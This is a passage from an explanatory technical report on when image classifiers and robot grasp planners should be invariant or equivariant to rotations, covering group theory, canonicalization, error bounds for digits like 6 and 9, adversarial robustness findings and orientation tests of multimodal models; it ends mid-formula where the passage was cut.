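# Choosing between invariance and equivariance in image classifiers and grasping robots

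## What invariance and equivariance are, and what a task must state

An invariant function gives the same output when its input undergoes a transformation such as a rotation, shift or reflection, while an equivariant function's output changes in a known, matching way. Machine learning has adopted both ideas because training data rarely cover every position and angle in which an object can appear. A model trained on upright cats, for example, may fail on a cat photographed upside down.

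Whether a model should be invariant or equivariant depends on its task. The diagnosis of a mole doesn't depend on the angle of the camera, so a program that classifies photographs of moles should be invariant to rotation. A robot that picks up a screwdriver needs to match the screwdriver's angle, so the program that computes the gripper's angle should be equivariant. If the screwdriver is turned by 30 degrees, the computed angle must turn by 30 degrees too. An invariant program would close the gripper at the same angle however the screwdriver lay, and would mostly miss.

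### Groups, actions and orbits

A transformation group is a set of transformations that can be combined and undone without leaving the set. It includes the transformation that does nothing. Turns by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a group called C4, which Keydana (2023), in *Upside down, a cat's still a cat*, introduces as the rotations that leave an unmarked square looking the same. All rotations in the plane form the larger group SO(2). Adding shifts gives SE(2), and rotations and shifts in three-dimensional space form SE(3). Rotations between −30 and +30 degrees do not form a group, since two turns of 20 degrees add up to 40. Training recipes often use a limited range like this, and a model that behaves well within it may still fail on an image turned by 40 degrees.

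A group action specifies what each transformation does to a particular kind of data. The textbook chapter *Foundations of Equivariant Deep Learning* requires that the do-nothing transformation leave the data unchanged, and that applying *h* and then *g* have the same effect as applying their combination *gh*. One group can act on many kinds of data. A quarter turn moves the pixels of an image, adds 90 degrees to an angle, and leaves the word "melanoma" unchanged.

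The orbit of an input is the set of all versions of it that the group can produce. Lindner, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) write it as Gx = {g·x | g ∈ G} in *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring*. Under C4, the orbit of an ordinary photograph has four members, but the orbit of a plus sign has only one because every quarter turn leaves it unchanged. Symmetric inputs like this cause problems that come up later in this report.

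### Invariance as a special case

Let *f* be the model, *x* an input and *g* a transformation from a group. The model is invariant if f(gx) = f(x) for every *g* and *x*, and equivariant if f(gx) = g f(x) for every *g* and *x*. In the second equation, the *g* on the left acts on the input and the *g* on the right acts on the output, so the first might rotate a grid of pixels while the second adds 90 degrees to an angle.

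Invariance is the special case of equivariance in which the group leaves every output unchanged. In that case g f(x) = f(x), so the equivariance equation f(gx) = g f(x) becomes the invariance equation f(gx) = f(x). If the group does not change a classifier's labels, an equivariant classifier assigns the same label to every input in an orbit.

Some classifiers should be equivariant even though they output a plain label. Mirroring an image and leaving it unchanged form a group of two transformations. For a program that reads road signs, this group also acts on the labels, since mirroring swaps "left turn" with "right turn" and leaves "no entry" as it is.

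### An example with four orientations

An arrowhead detector might output a list of scores for how well an image patch matches an arrowhead pointing in each of four directions. If the patch is turned by 90 degrees, every score moves one place along the list, and the last one moves to the front.

| | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° | Maximum | Position of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original patch | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 90° |
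| After a quarter turn | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 180° |

The whole list is equivariant because rotating the input shifts it in a known way. Its maximum value is invariant, but the position of that maximum is equivariant because it moved with the arrowhead from 90 to 180 degrees.

All four orientations of the patch produce 0.9, so if the next stage of the program receives only that number, no later calculation can recover the angle. If m(gx) = m(x), then k(m(gx)) = k(m(x)) for any function *k*. A network can therefore compute an invariant output from equivariant layers, but not an equivariant output from invariant layers.

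Discarding the angle too early can also reduce accuracy when the final answer should be invariant. In *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, Cohen and Welling (2016) point out that invariant features cannot show whether an object's parts are arranged correctly. If a network keeps only the maximum response to each part over all orientations, it cannot distinguish two arrowheads facing each other from two pointing the same way. They tested the idea on rotated MNIST, a set of handwritten digits turned to random angles. A conventional network misread 5.03% of the test digits. A network that kept only the maximum over four orientations after every layer misread 3.21%, and one that kept all four responses until the last layer misread 2.28%. Ordinary training seems to produce a similar order without it being built in. In 2026, measurements with *SEIS*, a method for scoring both properties layer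 by layer, showed that equivariance falls and invariance rises towards the deeper layers of trained image networks.

The position of the maximum response has two weaknesses that the maximum value does not have. For a plus sign, equivariance forces all four responses to be equal, so there is no single position to report. And because the position carries an angle, it can jump when the responses change only slightly. If the responses are (0.1, 0.90, 0.89, 0.1), raising the third by 0.02 moves the position by 90 degrees but raises the maximum by only 0.01.

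### Three ways to obtain either property

Augmentation adds transformed copies of the examples to the training data and leaves the architecture unchanged. For an invariant task, the copies keep their original labels. The skin-lesion classifier in *Calibration-Aware Heterogeneous Multimodal Ensemble for Multi-Class Skin Lesion Diagnosis* trained this way, on images with random flips and rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction. For an equivariant task, the label must be transformed too. *Turbulence teaches equivariance to neural networks* (2026) concerns networks that sharpen coarse pictures of fluid flow, where each random rotation applies to both the coarse input and the sharp target. Augmentation works with any architecture, which helps explain why *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) describes it as the predominant technique for encouraging approximate equivariance.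 In *The High Cost of Data Augmentation for Learning Equivariant Models*, Klintebäck, Ortner and Silberman (2026) proved that with randomly chosen rotations, the departure from exact symmetry shrinks only with the square root of their number, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many rotations. A carefully spaced set of rotations removed the error altogether. Their proof covers polynomial models of physical systems, not deep networks trained on photographs.

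Group convolution builds the symmetry into the network. An ordinary convolutional layer slides a small filter across the image and records how well it matches at each position. If the image shifts, the record shifts too, so the layer is already equivariant to shifts, but a filter tuned to horizontal edges responds weakly when the edge is vertical. Cohen and Welling applied each filter in every orientation of a group. With C4, one filter yields four maps, and a quarter turn of the image rotates each map and moves it one place along the stack, just as the four responses moved in the table. Later layers treat orientation as a third coordinate alongside the two for position, and turning one of their filters changes all three coordinates. Taking the maximum over orientations after the last layer makes the answer invariant to quarter turns, while omitting that step keeps it equivariant. The guarantee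 covers only rotations in the group, so a C4 network has no guarantee at 45 degrees, and a single layer that isn't equivariant removes the guarantee for the whole network. Finer groups help up to a point. *General E(2)-Equivariant Steerable CNNs* (2019) reports an error on rotated MNIST of 2.87% for a conventional network, 1.02% with four orientations and 0.80% with twelve, with no further gain from sixteen or twenty.

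Canonicalization turns each input to a standard orientation before an ordinary model processes it. For an equivariant task the program then turns the output back. Kaba, Mondal and colleagues (2022), in *Equivariance with Learned Canonicalization Functions*, train a small network to estimate the orientation. If c(x) is that estimate and *p* is the ordinary model, the whole system computes

f(x) = c(x) · p(c(x)⁻¹ x).

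This works because replacing *x* by *gx* changes the estimate from c(x) to g c(x), provided the small network is itself equivariant. The input that reaches *p* is then c(x)⁻¹ g⁻¹ g x = c(x)⁻¹ x, as before. The output of *p* is therefore the same, but it is turned back by g c(x) instead of c(x), so f(gx) = g f(x). In an invariant task, the output is not turned back, so f(gx) = f(x).

The estimate of orientation must now be equivariant, so symmetric inputs cause trouble there instead. For a plus sign, gx = x, so the estimate would have to satisfy c(x) = g c(x), which is impossible for a real rotation. Kaba and colleagues loosen the definition of equivariance to cover such inputs. Their method also doesn't guarantee continuity, as *Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks* (2025) notes, so a slight change to an image may switch the chosen orientation,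 as in the near-tie between 0.90 and 0.89. In *Equivariant Adaptation of Large Pretrained Models*, Mondal, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023) found a more practical problem, which is that a network trained on upright photographs does badly if the standard orientation happens to be upside down. They added a training term that pulls the estimate towards the orientation of the original data. With it they made Segment Anything, a large model that outlines objects in images, equivariant to quarter turns with 0.3% more parameters and 7.3% more running time.

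Mondal and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and measured its accuracy on upright images and its average accuracy over eight rotations. Augmentation with rotations of up to 10 degrees either way gave 96.97% upright and 57.77% on average. Augmentation over the full circle gave 94.91% and 90.11%. Learned canonicalization, without the added training term, gave 93.29% and 92.96%. The models whose accuracy fell less under rotation were also less accurate on upright images, which makes them a poor choice if nearly all the photographs to be classified are upright.

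Lindner and colleagues got a different ranking on EMNIST, a set of handwritten letters and digits, using shears and changes of scale as well as rotations. An equivariant network scored 83.9% on the transformed images, augmentation 82.1% and a learned canonicalizer 75.6%. The harder set of transformations may account for some of the difference. The methods can also be combined, and the equivariant network in that comparison was trained on augmented data too. Lindner and colleagues also tried canonicalization without training, by searching for the version of each image that most resembles the training data. This improved accuracy on transformed images but reduced it on upright ones, so they added a gate that leaves an image alone unless it looks unusual.

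### Declaring the task

None of these methods can determine the right answer after a transformation, so somebody has to declare the task by writing down what the model must output and how that output should change, if at all, under each transformation.

| Task | Transformation | What the output should do | How to compare the two answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnose a skin lesion | Rotate the photograph | Stay the same | Directly |
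| Read a left-turn arrow | Mirror the image | Swap to "right turn" | Swap left and right back first |
| Read a handwritten 6 | Turn the image by 180° | Change to 9 | Check the second answer against 9 |
| Choose a grasp pose | Rotate the object | Rotate with the object | Rotate the second pose back first |
| Predict whether a given grasp will succeed | Rotate the scene and the grasp together | Stay the same | Directly |

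In digit classification, a half turn exchanges 6 and 9 and leaves 8 unchanged, but it turns most 7s into shapes that have no label. So no rule can assign each of the ten digits a new label after a half turn, and a classifier that is invariant to half turns cannot distinguish 6 from 9.

The grasping rows describe the same robot and the same rotation, but the grasp pose should turn while the chance of success should stay the same. A grasp pose is a place and direction in the world, so it turns with the object. The chance of success depends only on how the gripper sits relative to the object, which doesn't change when both rotate together. If only the object rotates, the chance of success may well change. *Foundations of Equivariant Deep Learning* gives the general rule that, for a function with several inputs, equivariance concerns one transformation applied to all of them at once. "Invariant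 to rotation" is therefore an incomplete description of a task unless it also states which inputs rotate and through what range.

### Testing against the declaration

For an invariant task, we can test a model by comparing its answers on the original and transformed inputs. In *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness* (2021), Young, Fernandez and colleagues did this with networks that distinguish melanomas from harmless moles about as well as dermatologists do. They rotated and flipped the photographs and altered brightness and contrast. These changes led to wrong predictions for between 6.5% and 22% of lesions, depending on the test set, although such changes are a standard part of training. The figures pool all the changes, so they are not error rates for rotation alone. The median shift in the predicted probability of melanoma was only 0.014, but a diagnosis depends on a threshold,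 and in one set of 101 lesions, 16 predictions crossed it.

The same test gives wrong results for an equivariant task. Suppose a grasp planner outputs 40 degrees, then outputs 70 after someone turns the object by 30 degrees. The planner is correct, but a direct comparison finds a discrepancy of 30 degrees. The tester must first undo the turn on the second output, which gives 70 − 30 = 40 and matches the first. A planner that output 40 both times would pass the direct comparison, but undoing the turn would give 10 degrees instead of 40 and reveal the fault. In symbols, the tester compares g⁻¹f(gx) with f(x), and the formal definition of robustness for equivariant tasks adds a bound on how far apart they may be.

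A classifier can give consistent answers and still be wrong. One that calls every lesion harmless is perfectly invariant, so Young and colleagues separately counted the lesions that their model got wrong in every version. Worst-case accuracy measures both consistency and correctness, since it counts an input only if the model answers correctly under every transformation in the allowed range. It can be far below the average. With full-circle augmentation, Mondal and colleagues got an average accuracy of 90.11% over eight rotations, an error rate of 9.89%. If the errors all fell on the same photographs, the worst-case accuracy over those rotations would also be about 90%. If each error fell on a different photograph, about 79% of the photographs would fail at one of the angles, and the worst-case accuracy would be about 21%.

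## Handwritten digits: when rotation changes the right answer

A classifier that is invariant to half turns confuses 6 with 9, but the invariance is right for a 0, which looks the same upside down. For a 4 it creates no direct conflict, because upside-down 4s don't occur in ordinary collections of digits. *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) calls the first case incorrect, the second correct and the third extrinsic, and works out the minimum error that a mismatch causes.

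### Correct, incorrect and extrinsic symmetry

Let t(x) be the true answer for an input *x*, and let p(x) be how often *x* occurs in the data. Suppose *x* occurs and *g* is a transformation from the model's group. If gx also occurs, the model's symmetry is correct at *x* when t(gx) = g t(x) and incorrect when the two differ. If gx never occurs, so that p(gx) = 0, the symmetry is extrinsic at *x*. In digit classification, *g* transforms the image but not the label, so g t(x) = t(x).

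| Digit | After a half turn | Does the result occur in the data? | True label of the result | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Yes | 0 | Correct |
| 6 | 9 | Yes | 9 | Incorrect |
| 9 | 6 | Yes | 6 | Incorrect |
| 4 | Upside-down 4 | No | None | Extrinsic |

Each of these relations applies to one input and one transformation, so a single model can have all three. They also depend on the data and on how the task is defined. If someone adds upside-down 4s to the collection and labels them 4, the symmetry becomes correct for the 4. In rotated MNIST, a 6 keeps its label at every angle because the label is the digit the writer meant, while a program that reads house numbers has to report what a passer-by would see.

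### The least error an invariant classifier can make

An invariant classifier gives one label to a whole orbit. If the images in the orbit have different true labels, the best it can do is choose the most probable label and get the rest wrong. Wang and colleagues call the probability of the rest the total dissent of the orbit:

k(Gx) = min over labels *y* of the total probability of images in Gx whose true label is not *y*.

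Adding this up over all orbits gives the bound:

error ≥ Σ k(Gx).

For continuous groups such as SO(2), the sum becomes an integral. A flexible enough invariant model reaches the bound exactly, so no tighter general bound exists.

Suppose that the ten digits are equally common and that rotating any 6 by 180 degrees gives an equally likely 9. The 6s and 9s then make up 20% of the images, and each 6 pairs with a 9. The classifier gets at least one image in each pair wrong, so its error is at least 10%, regardless of its size or how long it trains.

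The bound shrinks if the labels are unbalanced or the match is imperfect. If 15% of images are 6s and 5% are 9s, and each pair is three times as likely to appear as a 6, the best invariant classifier labels every pair "6" and misclassifies 5% of images. If the digits are equally common but only 60% of the 6s have a matching 9, 12% of images belong to mixed pairs and the bound is 6%.

This figure is an average over images as they come. Someone who can choose whether to turn each image upside down can cause twice as many errors. The classifier gets one image in each pair wrong, so it misclassifies every 6 and every 9 either as written or upside down. If turning the image changes the right answer between 6 and 9, the worst-case error in the first example is at least 20%.

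A similar argument works when the output is a number or a vector and the error is the squared distance from the truth. An invariant model must output a single value *c* for the whole orbit. The average of the true answers is the value with the smallest mean squared error, and the error that remains is their variance:

error ≥ Σ P(Gx) · Var(t over Gx),

where P(Gx) is the probability of the orbit. Consider a model that should output the direction of an arrowhead as a vector of length 1. Over four equally likely quarter turns, the true answers are (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Their average is (0, 0), at distance 1 from each, so the squared error is at least 1. The best invariant model outputs no direction at all.

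When *g* acts on the output by rotations or reflections, the bound for an equivariant model uses the variance of g⁻¹t(gx), the true answers after each has been turned back. In the arrowhead example, all four turn back to (1, 0), so the variance and the bound are both zero. If the task required the opposite direction at one of the four orientations, the turned-back answers would be (1, 0) three times and (−1, 0) once. Their variance is 0.75, so an equivariant model would have an error of at least 0.75. Wang and colleagues tested both bounds on randomly generated functions and found that the trained invariant network exceeded its predicted error by only 0.2% and the equivariant network by 0.1%.

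### The bound in practice

For the digit experiment, Wang and colleagues built a network invariant to quarter turns and mirror reflections, a group of eight transformations called D4. They compared it with an ordinary convolutional network of similar size, training each on 5,000 images. The table gives accuracy in percent on upright test digits.

| | All digits | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
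| Printed, ordinary | 96.62 | 97.06 | 98.04 | 94.93 | 93.65 | 96.13 |
| Printed, invariant | 92.50 | 96.94 | 97.91 | 63.08 | 95.88 | 76.17 |
| Handwritten, ordinary | 98.21 | 98.62 | 98.08 | 97.99 | 96.98 | 96.81 |
| Handwritten, invariant | 96.15 | 91.84 | 95.49 | 93.71 | 97.73 | 95.34 |

On printed digits, the loss in accuracy is almost entirely on 6 and 9, as the theory predicts. The network's 92.5% accuracy is above the predicted ceiling of 90%, which assumed that a rotated 9 matches a 6 exactly. This is probably because the two differ slightly in some fonts.

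Handwritten 6s and 9s differ more, since many people give the 9 a straight stem. This is also why the rotation-equivariant networks in *General E(2)-Equivariant Steerable CNNs* could misread fewer than 1% of rotated MNIST digits. Reflections did more harm in handwriting. A mirrored 2 can pass for a 5, and a quarter turn followed by a flip can turn a 4 into a 7. The invariant network lost almost 7 points on the 2, so adding reflections that seem harmless to a group may reduce accuracy on digits that rotation alone would not have affected.

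The robot experiment used a simulated arm and a policy that mirrors its action when the scene is mirrored. The arm had to either stack a triangle on a cube, where mirroring is correct, or push two objects to fixed opposite sides, where mirroring is incorrect because left and right have different meanings. If a fraction *c* of the episodes are stacking, the bound limits the policy's success rate to 0.5 + 0.5*c*. As Wang and colleagues varied *c*, the measured rate stayed close to this limit, while an ordinary network's success rate hardly changed.

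Extrinsic symmetry has no such bound. Labeling an upside-down 4 as a 4 doesn't contradict anything in the data, so k(Gx) is zero. Earlier work by several of the same researchers found that extrinsic symmetry can improve performance on the original data, probably because a constrained network can represent fewer functions and so needs fewer examples.

Invariance can also do harm by removing the easiest clue to the answer. Wang and colleagues give an example with four points, two of each class, where the class depends only on whether a point lies above or below a horizontal plane. A linear classifier separates them perfectly. If it must be invariant to reflection in that plane, it cannot use height. In the remaining two coordinates, each class occupies two diagonally opposite corners of a square, so a linear classifier can get at most three of the four points right.

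The robot had the same problem in another version of the sorting job, where the left and right halves of the workspace were different shades of gray. A mirrored scene never occurred in the data, so the symmetry was extrinsic. The mirror-equivariant policy could tell the sides apart only by learning which of ten shades belonged to which side. It succeeded in 71.5% of trials, compared with 99.5% for an ordinary network that could use left and right directly. Wang and colleagues leave open how to predict whether an extrinsic symmetry will help, so for now a designer has to train both versions and compare them.

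### Excessive invariance as a security failure

A network can have an incorrect invariance that nobody built into it. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) showed that ordinary training produces networks that ignore large changes to what an image depicts.

Jacobsen and colleagues used an invertible network, whose full output contains enough information to reconstruct the input exactly. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, 1,000 of the output numbers are class scores, and the classifier doesn't use the rest. The researchers combined the scores from one photograph with the unused numbers from another, then ran the network backwards to produce an image. It looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same 1,000 probabilities as the first. The network's error rate was 29.5%, similar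 to those of two standard networks, VGG19 (28.7%) and ResNet18 (30.4%). A gradient search produced nearly the same effect on ResNet152, which is not invertible.

Jacobsen and colleagues blame the cross-entropy loss, the usual training objective for classifiers. It rewards the right label but not the use of every feature relevant to it, so once a few features suffice, the network can ignore the others. As a remedy, they train a second classifier to predict the label from the ignored numbers, and train the main network to make that impossible. The evidence about the class then has to go into the scores. Their proof that this works assumes that an attacker's changes don't make the ignored numbers more informative about the class.

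These images could differ from the original by any amount. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, asked what happens when the change must be small. Most research on pixel attacks looks for a small change that leaves the true label alone and alters the model's answer. Tramèr and colleagues looked for the reverse, an image x* with

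f(x*) = f(x), t(x*) ≠ t(x) and ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε.

In one example, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, but the model still classifies it as a 3. If a bank used such a model to read cheques, somebody could alter an amount so that the bank's staff and software read different numbers.

To find these images automatically, they searched the other classes for the digit closest to the original, allowing small rotations and shifts to align the two, and then changed the original to look more like it. They made 100 examples for each type of attack and asked people to label them, counting a success when about 70% or more agreed on a new label. When each pixel could change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, the automatic method succeeded on 37% of images and editing by hand on 88%. At a limit of 0.3, the figures were 21% and 26%.

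Tramèr and colleagues then tested a model that, for 87% of test digits, was proven to keep the original label when each pixel changed by up to 0.4. On images altered within that limit, the model's label matched people's in 60% of cases for the automatic attack and 12% for the handmade one. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed a constant label over a region where the right label changes, just as a network invariant to half turns is guaranteed to give 6 and 9 the same label.

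A smaller limit doesn't solve the problem for every image, because some images are closer than others to a real change of class, and pixel distance is a poor measure of how different two digits look. A limit that is too small leaves pixel attacks possible outside it, while one that is too large makes the model ignore real changes. Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding a distance measure that always puts images of the same class closer together than images of different classes is as hard as classifying the images, because one could then give any image the label of its nearest neighbour. They also found that training against even small pixel changes, below 0.1, made models more vulnerable to label-changing attacks than undefended models were.

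### Saying which way up a picture is

Some tasks require the information that rotation invariance removes. For example, a program that identifies a photograph's orientation must change its answer with every quarter turn. An invariant classifier gives the same answer for all four orientations, so if they are equally common, its accuracy is at most 25%.

The task has practical uses. Many cameras store portrait shots sideways and add a tag recording how to turn them for viewing, which software can lose or ignore. Shi and Gong (2026), in *Which Way Is Up?*, turned three of every twelve photographs sideways before passing them to models that reconstruct a scene in three dimensions. All five models placed the cameras less accurately, with scores falling by 0.03 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1.

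In *RotBench*, Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025) tested whether multimodal models, which answer questions about images in words, can identify a picture's orientation. They removed pictures that look much the same at every angle, such as a tabletop seen from above. They turned each remaining picture counter-clockwise by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees and asked for the angle as a multiple-choice question, shuffling the answer letters each time. The table gives accuracy in percent on the 50 pictures they also tested people on.

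| | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99 | 99 | 99 | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 41 | 81 | 59 |
| o3 | 100 | 45 | 70 | 48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 50 | 72 | 40 |
| GPT-4o | 87 | 65 | 85 | 21 |
| GPT-4o with voting | 86 | 88 | 80 | 86 |

The models recognised upright pictures and usually upside-down ones, but confused the two sideways orientations. In a separate test with only sideways pictures, GPT-4o behaved almost like an invariant classifier. It answered "counter-clockwise" for 248 of 300 counter-clockwise pictures and for 259 of 300 clockwise ones. It therefore got 289 of 600 right, slightly fewer than the 300 it would have got by always giving the same answer.

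The voting method in the last row needs no training. The program turns the picture by each of the four angles, queries the model for the orientation each time, subtracts the turn it added and takes the most common result. The whole system is then equivariant to quarter turns however the model behaves, because turning the original picture only changes the order of the four queries and adds the same angle to every corrected answer. Accuracy should therefore be about the same at all four angles, and it was, although ties and inconsistent replies can still cause differences. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a much weaker open model, got between 52% and 56% at every angle with voting, compared with 3% to 95% without it. Voting needs four queries per picture and works only if the possible angles are known in advance.

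Fine-tuning helped less. Niu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 1,000 other photographs, and its accuracy on upside-down pictures rose to about 80%. Its accuracy on sideways pictures fluctuated, rising at 90 degrees when it fell at 270.

Small networks built for this task do much better. Shi and Gong tested two, one of them released in 2020, that turned 95% to 100% of rotated photographs upright. The photographs differed from those in RotBench, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but an ordinary image classifier can evidently do the task. The networks also turned 3% to 5% of the photographs that were already upright. This is a usual drawback of canonicalization, and it made the reconstructions slightly worse when every photograph was already upright.

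Wasif, Sandhu and Hu (2026) found similar failures on simpler images in *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts*, which tested four chat applications on the opticians' chart where a letter E points up, down, left or right. Accuracy ranged from 43% for Gemini to 97% for GPT, both in fast mode. When every E on a chart pointed the same way, Gemini nearly always gave them all the same direction, but often the wrong one, most commonly answering "right". A check for consistency alone would have missed these errors. Claude read none of the upward-pointing Es correctly in the chat application's fast mode but all of them through the programming interface, so the surrounding software may matter as much as the model. Wasif and colleagues did not record the exact model version in every session.

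The closest test to the 6-and-9 case is RotOutBench, which Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Readable Yet Unpredictable*. A model receives an image of a short string and must predict how it would read after a half turn. For example, 86 would become 98. The best of nine open-weight models, MiniCPM-V-4.5, correctly read about 95% of the original strings and 96% of the turned ones when shown them, but predicted only 6% of the turned readings from the originals. Prediction remained much harder than reading when the models received the strings as text, so errors in visual recognition can't be the whole explanation.

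The features inside these models do change with rotation. In *Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations*, Gopinath, Krishnaswamy and Draper (2026) fitted a linear formula to predict the angle from the image features of four open multimodal models that had failed to name angles, and its average error was below 3 degrees. They fitted a separate formula for each set of images and tested it on new angles of the same images, so the features carry the angle, but one formula may not work for every picture. In *Rotated, but How Far?*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap for objects turned about a vertical axis. GPT-5.4 could tell that an object had turned in 98% of cases but chose the correct range of angles from three options in only 53%. In the open models they examined, a linear formula applied to the internal features did better than the models' own answers. The invariance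 in these models' answers therefore seems to come largely from how the rest of the model uses the image features.

### Training features to keep the rotation

Many image networks learn general-purpose features that other programs later use for tasks the trainers didn't foresee. Contrastive learning, a common way to do this without labels, trains the network to give similar features to two altered copies of the same picture and different features to different pictures. If the alterations include rotation, this training pushes the network to discard the angle. That suits a later task such as diagnosing moles, but not straightening photographs, which requires knowing the angle.

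Equivariant contrastive learning, which Dangovski and colleagues proposed in 2022, also trains the network to predict which transformation produced the copy. The network can do this only if its features retain that information. In *Steerable Equivariant Representation Learning*, Bhardwaj, McClinton and colleagues (2023) point out that this training makes features sensitive to a transformation without providing a rule for how they change.

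Bhardwaj and colleagues learn such a rule as well. Let e(x) be the features of an image, and let g(x; θ) be the image after a transformation of size θ. They train a small additional network *M* to make the change directly in the features, by minimising

‖M(e(x), θ) − e(g(x; θ))‖².

If *M* works, a program can compute the features of a transformed image without processing the image again. The features are then equivariant, with *M* as the matching change, and Bhardwaj and colleagues call them steerable. The network could make *M* trivial by giving every version of an image identical features, so they add another training term that pushes apart the features of different images and also those of different versions of the same image.

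The experiments used crops and colour changes rather than rotation, with a ResNet-50 trained on labelled ImageNet photographs. On ordinary photographs, the steerable network scored 74.96% and the standard one 75.17%. On each of four other datasets, a simple classifier did better with the steerable network's features than with the standard network's, most clearly on a set of flower species (87.17% against 84.38%).

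ImageNet-C tests classifiers on images damaged by noise, blur, fog and other corruptions. The steerable network was more accurate on all 15 types, with gains from 1.6 points for changes in brightness (39.26% against 37.69%) to 3.6 points for Gaussian noise (37.53% against 33.89%). Keeping information about crops and colours evidently did no harm. Whether it caused the gains is less clear, because the steerable network also trained on extra altered copies and with the term that pushes features apart, and Bhardwaj and colleagues don't separate these effects.

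### Invariance over a limited range

People write digits at a slant but seldom upside down, so a digit reader may only need to tolerate turns of about 30 degrees, which would still let it tell a 6 from a 9. This range has to be measured from a starting position, such as upright. If no turn of up to 30 degrees ever changed the classifier's answer for any image, the classifier would be invariant to all rotations, because small turns add up to large ones. Six turns of 30 degrees take a 6 to a 9, so a classifier that tells them apart has to change its answer somewhere between the two.

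Averaging a classifier's scores over turns from −θ to +θ gives approximate invariance. If the scores lie between 0 and 1, turning the image by a smaller angle δ changes each average by at most δ/(2θ), because only the ends of the range differ. With θ = 30 degrees, a turn of 10 degrees changes each averaged score by at most one sixth. Widening the range makes the scores steadier, but once θ exceeds 90 degrees, the range around a 6 overlaps the range around its matching 9. At θ = 120 degrees, half of the turned images in each average also appear in the other. At θ = 180 degrees, the averages are identical, and the 10% bound applies again.

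The range can also be learned by treating θ as a trainable parameter. Ordinary training gives little reason to widen it, so the objective needs a term that rewards a wide range. Widening the range then makes 6 and 9 harder to tell apart, which raises the classification loss and limits how far the range grows. A single learned range is still a compromise, since a 0 could be rotated by any angle and keep its label. Wang, Zhu and colleagues note that some augmentation methods instead choose transformations for each class or each image, which in their terms keeps correct and extrinsic symmetry and avoids incorrect symmetry. A range for each class can guide training but not the final prediction, when the class is still unknown. A range for each image has to be inferred from the image, and the right range can't be determined from a shape that could be either a 9 or an upside-down 6.

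How well a limited range of rotations works depends mainly on whether the images stay within it. In the CIFAR-10 comparison by Mondal and colleagues, training with rotations of up to 10 degrees did slightly better on upright photographs than training with rotations over the full circle, but far worse when the photographs were rotated to any of eight angles. The experiments by Wang, Zhu and colleagues cover only fixed symmetries, so they don't measure how much accuracy a learned range would recover on 6s and 9s.

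## Photographs under small rotations and shifts chosen to cause errors

The declared task is to name the object in a photograph, and the label should stay the same under every small rotation and shift. A photograph of a dog still shows a dog if you tilt it by 20 degrees or move the dog slightly to one side. A half turn can make a 6 look like a 9, but no tilt of up to 30 degrees turns one kind of object into another. If a classifier's label changes under such a tilt, at least one of its two answers is wrong.

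### Searching for the worst transformation

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, measured how many errors someone could cause by choosing the rotation and shift. They allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees either way and shifts of up to about 10% of the image size, which is 3 pixels in a CIFAR-10 photograph. For each image *x* with label *y*, they looked for the shift (δu, δv) and angle θ that maximise the classifier's loss:

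max L(f(T(x; δu, δv, θ)), y).

Here *T* produces the transformed image, and the loss *L* is high when the classifier gives the right label a low score.

They compared three search methods. A gradient search starts from a random angle and shift and takes 200 small steps, each in the direction that raises the loss fastest. Worst-of-ten draws ten random transformations and keeps the most damaging one. Grid search tries all 775 combinations of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts. Only the gradient search needs access to the network's internals. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of networks with standard training.

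| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 99.31 | 92.62 | 75.96 |
| One random transformation | 94.23 | 60.93 | 63.39 |
| Gradient search | 79.84 | 62.69 | 63.12 |
| Worst of ten | 73.32 | 20.13 | 47.83 |
| Grid search | 26.02 | 2.80 | 31.42 |

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using 200 gradient steps to find a rotation and shift lowered accuracy about as much as picking one at random. Gradients work well for pixel attacks, where an attacker can adjust thousands of numbers and searches from different starting points tend to reach similar losses. A rotation and shift have only three. When Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift, they found many low peaks, so a search that only climbs usually stops at a peak where the classifier is still right. On MNIST there were fewer peaks but large flat regions, where the gradient gives no direction. The angles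 that cause errors on one photograph also need not be next to each other, so a classifier may fail at 7 and 21 degrees but succeed at 14.

Rotating and shifting an image pushes some of it out of the frame, which might have explained the errors. Engstrom and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a black border wide enough to keep the whole picture in view. Grid search still reduced accuracy to 6.55% on CIFAR-10 and 15.38% on ImageNet.

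Combining rotation and shift causes more errors than either alone. On CIFAR-10, the worst shift left 66.17% of photographs correctly classified, the worst rotation left 24.71%, and the worst combination of the two left 2.80%.

### Why the average hides the failures

The CIFAR-10 network classified photographs correctly 60.93% of the time under a random transformation, but its worst-case accuracy was 2.80%, so nearly every photograph had at least one transformation that caused an error.

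Suppose that a fraction *p* of the allowed transformations cause an error on a particular photograph. The chance that *k* random draws include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

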